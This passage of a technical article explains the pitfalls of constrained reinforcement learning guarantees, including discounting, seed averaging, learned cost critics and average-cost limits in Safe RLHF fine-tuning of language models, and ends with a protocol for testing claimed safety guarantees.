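Discounting matters because these episodes last 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at each of the first 25 steps has a discounted cost of 22. If it incurs the same costs at steps 501 to 525, its discounted cost is only 0.15. Both episodes have an undiscounted cost of 25, so a theorem about discounted cost guarantees very little about the costs an agent incurs late in an episode.

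Averaging costs over the end of training again lets policies below the limit offset policies that exceed it. In Spoor and colleagues' study, the last 5% of training covers about 88 successive policies, so an average within the limit does not show that the last policy meets it.

Averaging over seeds hides differences between agents. On PointGoal, the gradient update's average cost was 9.06, with a standard deviation of 2.46 across seeds. If the costs are normally distributed, about 35% of training runs end above the limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should therefore train with a stricter limit than the real one. That seems wise for anyone who plans to train and deploy a single agent.

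Learned cost estimates cause a different problem because they are part of the algorithm. Liu and colleagues found that their cost critic could consistently overestimate or underestimate future costs, so they subtract its average error, estimated from recent episodes, a correction they describe as a heuristic. Suppose two states are equally common and have true future costs of 10 and 30, and the critic predicts 20 for both. The average error is zero, so the correction changes nothing, and the state with a true cost of 30 still appears to meet a limit of 25.

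Many benchmark results use a single cost limit of 25 for every task. An algorithm can look reliable simply because its limit is easy to meet. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at least two limits per task, one where the curve of return against cost is steep and one where it is flatter. For PointGoal, they suggest 15 and 40.

### Language models and average harm

Researchers also use constrained reinforcement learning to fine-tune language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from their preferences to score answers, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. A single score therefore has to cover both helpfulness and harm.

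In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai and colleagues ask people to judge which answer is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. They train a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harm judgements. The cost model assigns positive costs to harmful answers and negative costs to safe ones. They then train the language model to maximise average reward subject to a limit on average cost.

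In CMDP terms, the state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). Both models score only the finished answer. Training uses a version of PPO-Lagrangian with an extra penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. The multiplier λ depends on a moving average of recent costs, which makes training less noisy but λ slower to respond. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same approach to models that also accept images.

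Under this approach, very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Suppose the limit on average cost is 0, and a model gives 90 answers with a cost of −1 and 10 harmful answers with a cost of 9. The average is 0, so the model meets the limit even though one answer in ten is harmful.

The result also depends on the mix of prompts. If the developers add another 90 harmless prompts, each with a cost of −1, the average falls to −0.47. The average is now below the limit, so the algorithm lowers λ, although the answers to the dangerous prompts haven't changed. After release, a user who sends only dangerous prompts gets a much higher average cost than the developers measured.

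It therefore helps to look at the whole distribution of costs. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports this distribution for the language model Alpaca-7B before and after constrained fine-tuning. However, the costs come from the same kind of learned cost model that guides the training. If that cost model scores a harmful answer as safe, fine-tuning can encourage such answers and the evaluation will not detect them.

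One remedy is to penalise each harmful answer separately. In the example with 100 answers, the average exceeds the limit by max(0, 0) = 0. If we set every negative cost to 0 before averaging, the average becomes 0.9, which is over the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) applies this idea by penalising violations on each prompt separately.

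A model can give many different answers to the same prompt. If it refuses a dangerous request nine times in ten and complies once, its average cost for that prompt may still be within the limit, but a user who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty. This stops λ from oscillating, but the penalty applies only when the average cost of a batch exceeds the limit, so the example with 100 answers would receive no penalty. Changing how the algorithm enforces the limit does not fix the problem in that example, which is that the limit is on the average cost.

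Another option is to solve for the multiplier once and leave the language model's weights alone. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) takes this route with a method called LARA. It works because of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best policy for a fixed λ has a known form:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp((reward − λ · cost) / β).

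The dual problem is then convex with one unknown, λ, so a simple search can solve it. The penalty also removes ties between policies, as the entropy term does in regularised primal-dual methods, so only the right policy is optimal at the right λ.

But the formula applies to complete answers, while a language model generates one token at a time. Applying it exactly at each token would require knowing how each unfinished answer is likely to end. LARA's token-level version is a heuristic, so the exact solution of the dual problem does not carry over to the text that users see. The limit also still applies only to average cost.

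Other recent work changes the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes two such methods. HC-RLHF (2025) is meant to give a guarantee that holds with high confidence despite limited data, and RAD (2026) constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) presents a method that is meant to be safe with probability 1 and, like Sauté RL, starts from a CMDP. Any such guarantee depends on how accurately the cost model identifies harmful answers.

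Limits on average cost remain common. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to test a new algorithm on Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters. A model this small is reasonable for a first test of an optimiser, but the result is weak evidence about the much larger models that people use.

### Testing a claimed guarantee

A test of a guarantee should measure the same quantity as the theorem, for the policy that the engineer will deploy. For a limit on expected cost, this involves several steps:

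1. Freeze the final policy, together with any multiplier or remaining allowance that it observes.
2. Run it on new episodes from the intended starting states, and compute the cost with the theorem's discount factor as well as without discounting.
3. Report each seed separately, with a confidence interval, the worst seed and the share of episodes over the limit.
4. Compare the cost critic's predictions with the measured costs, especially in dangerous states.
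5. Repeat the test with at least one limit that clearly reduces the reward.

Checking that a trained agent meets its cost limit can take many episodes. The cost of an episode on PointGoal often has a standard deviation of around 25. If a policy's average cost is 24 and the limit is 25, it takes about 1,700 episodes to show with 95% confidence that the policy meets the limit. Ten episodes give a standard error of about 8, far too large to distinguish 24 from 25. In simulation, running 1,700 episodes adds little to the 35,000 that each agent in Spoor and colleagues' study needed for training.

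If the claim also covers training, the researchers should record the cost of every policy the agent ran, from the first episode on, and add up the hard violation. Stooke and colleagues do this, but with noisy estimates from the training data.

Evaluators of a language model should report results separately for each type of prompt and sample many answers to each dangerous prompt. People, or a judge not used in training, should decide which answers are harmful. If none of 3,000 independent answers is harmful, the evaluators can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful answers is below about 0.1%, but only for prompts like the ones they tested.
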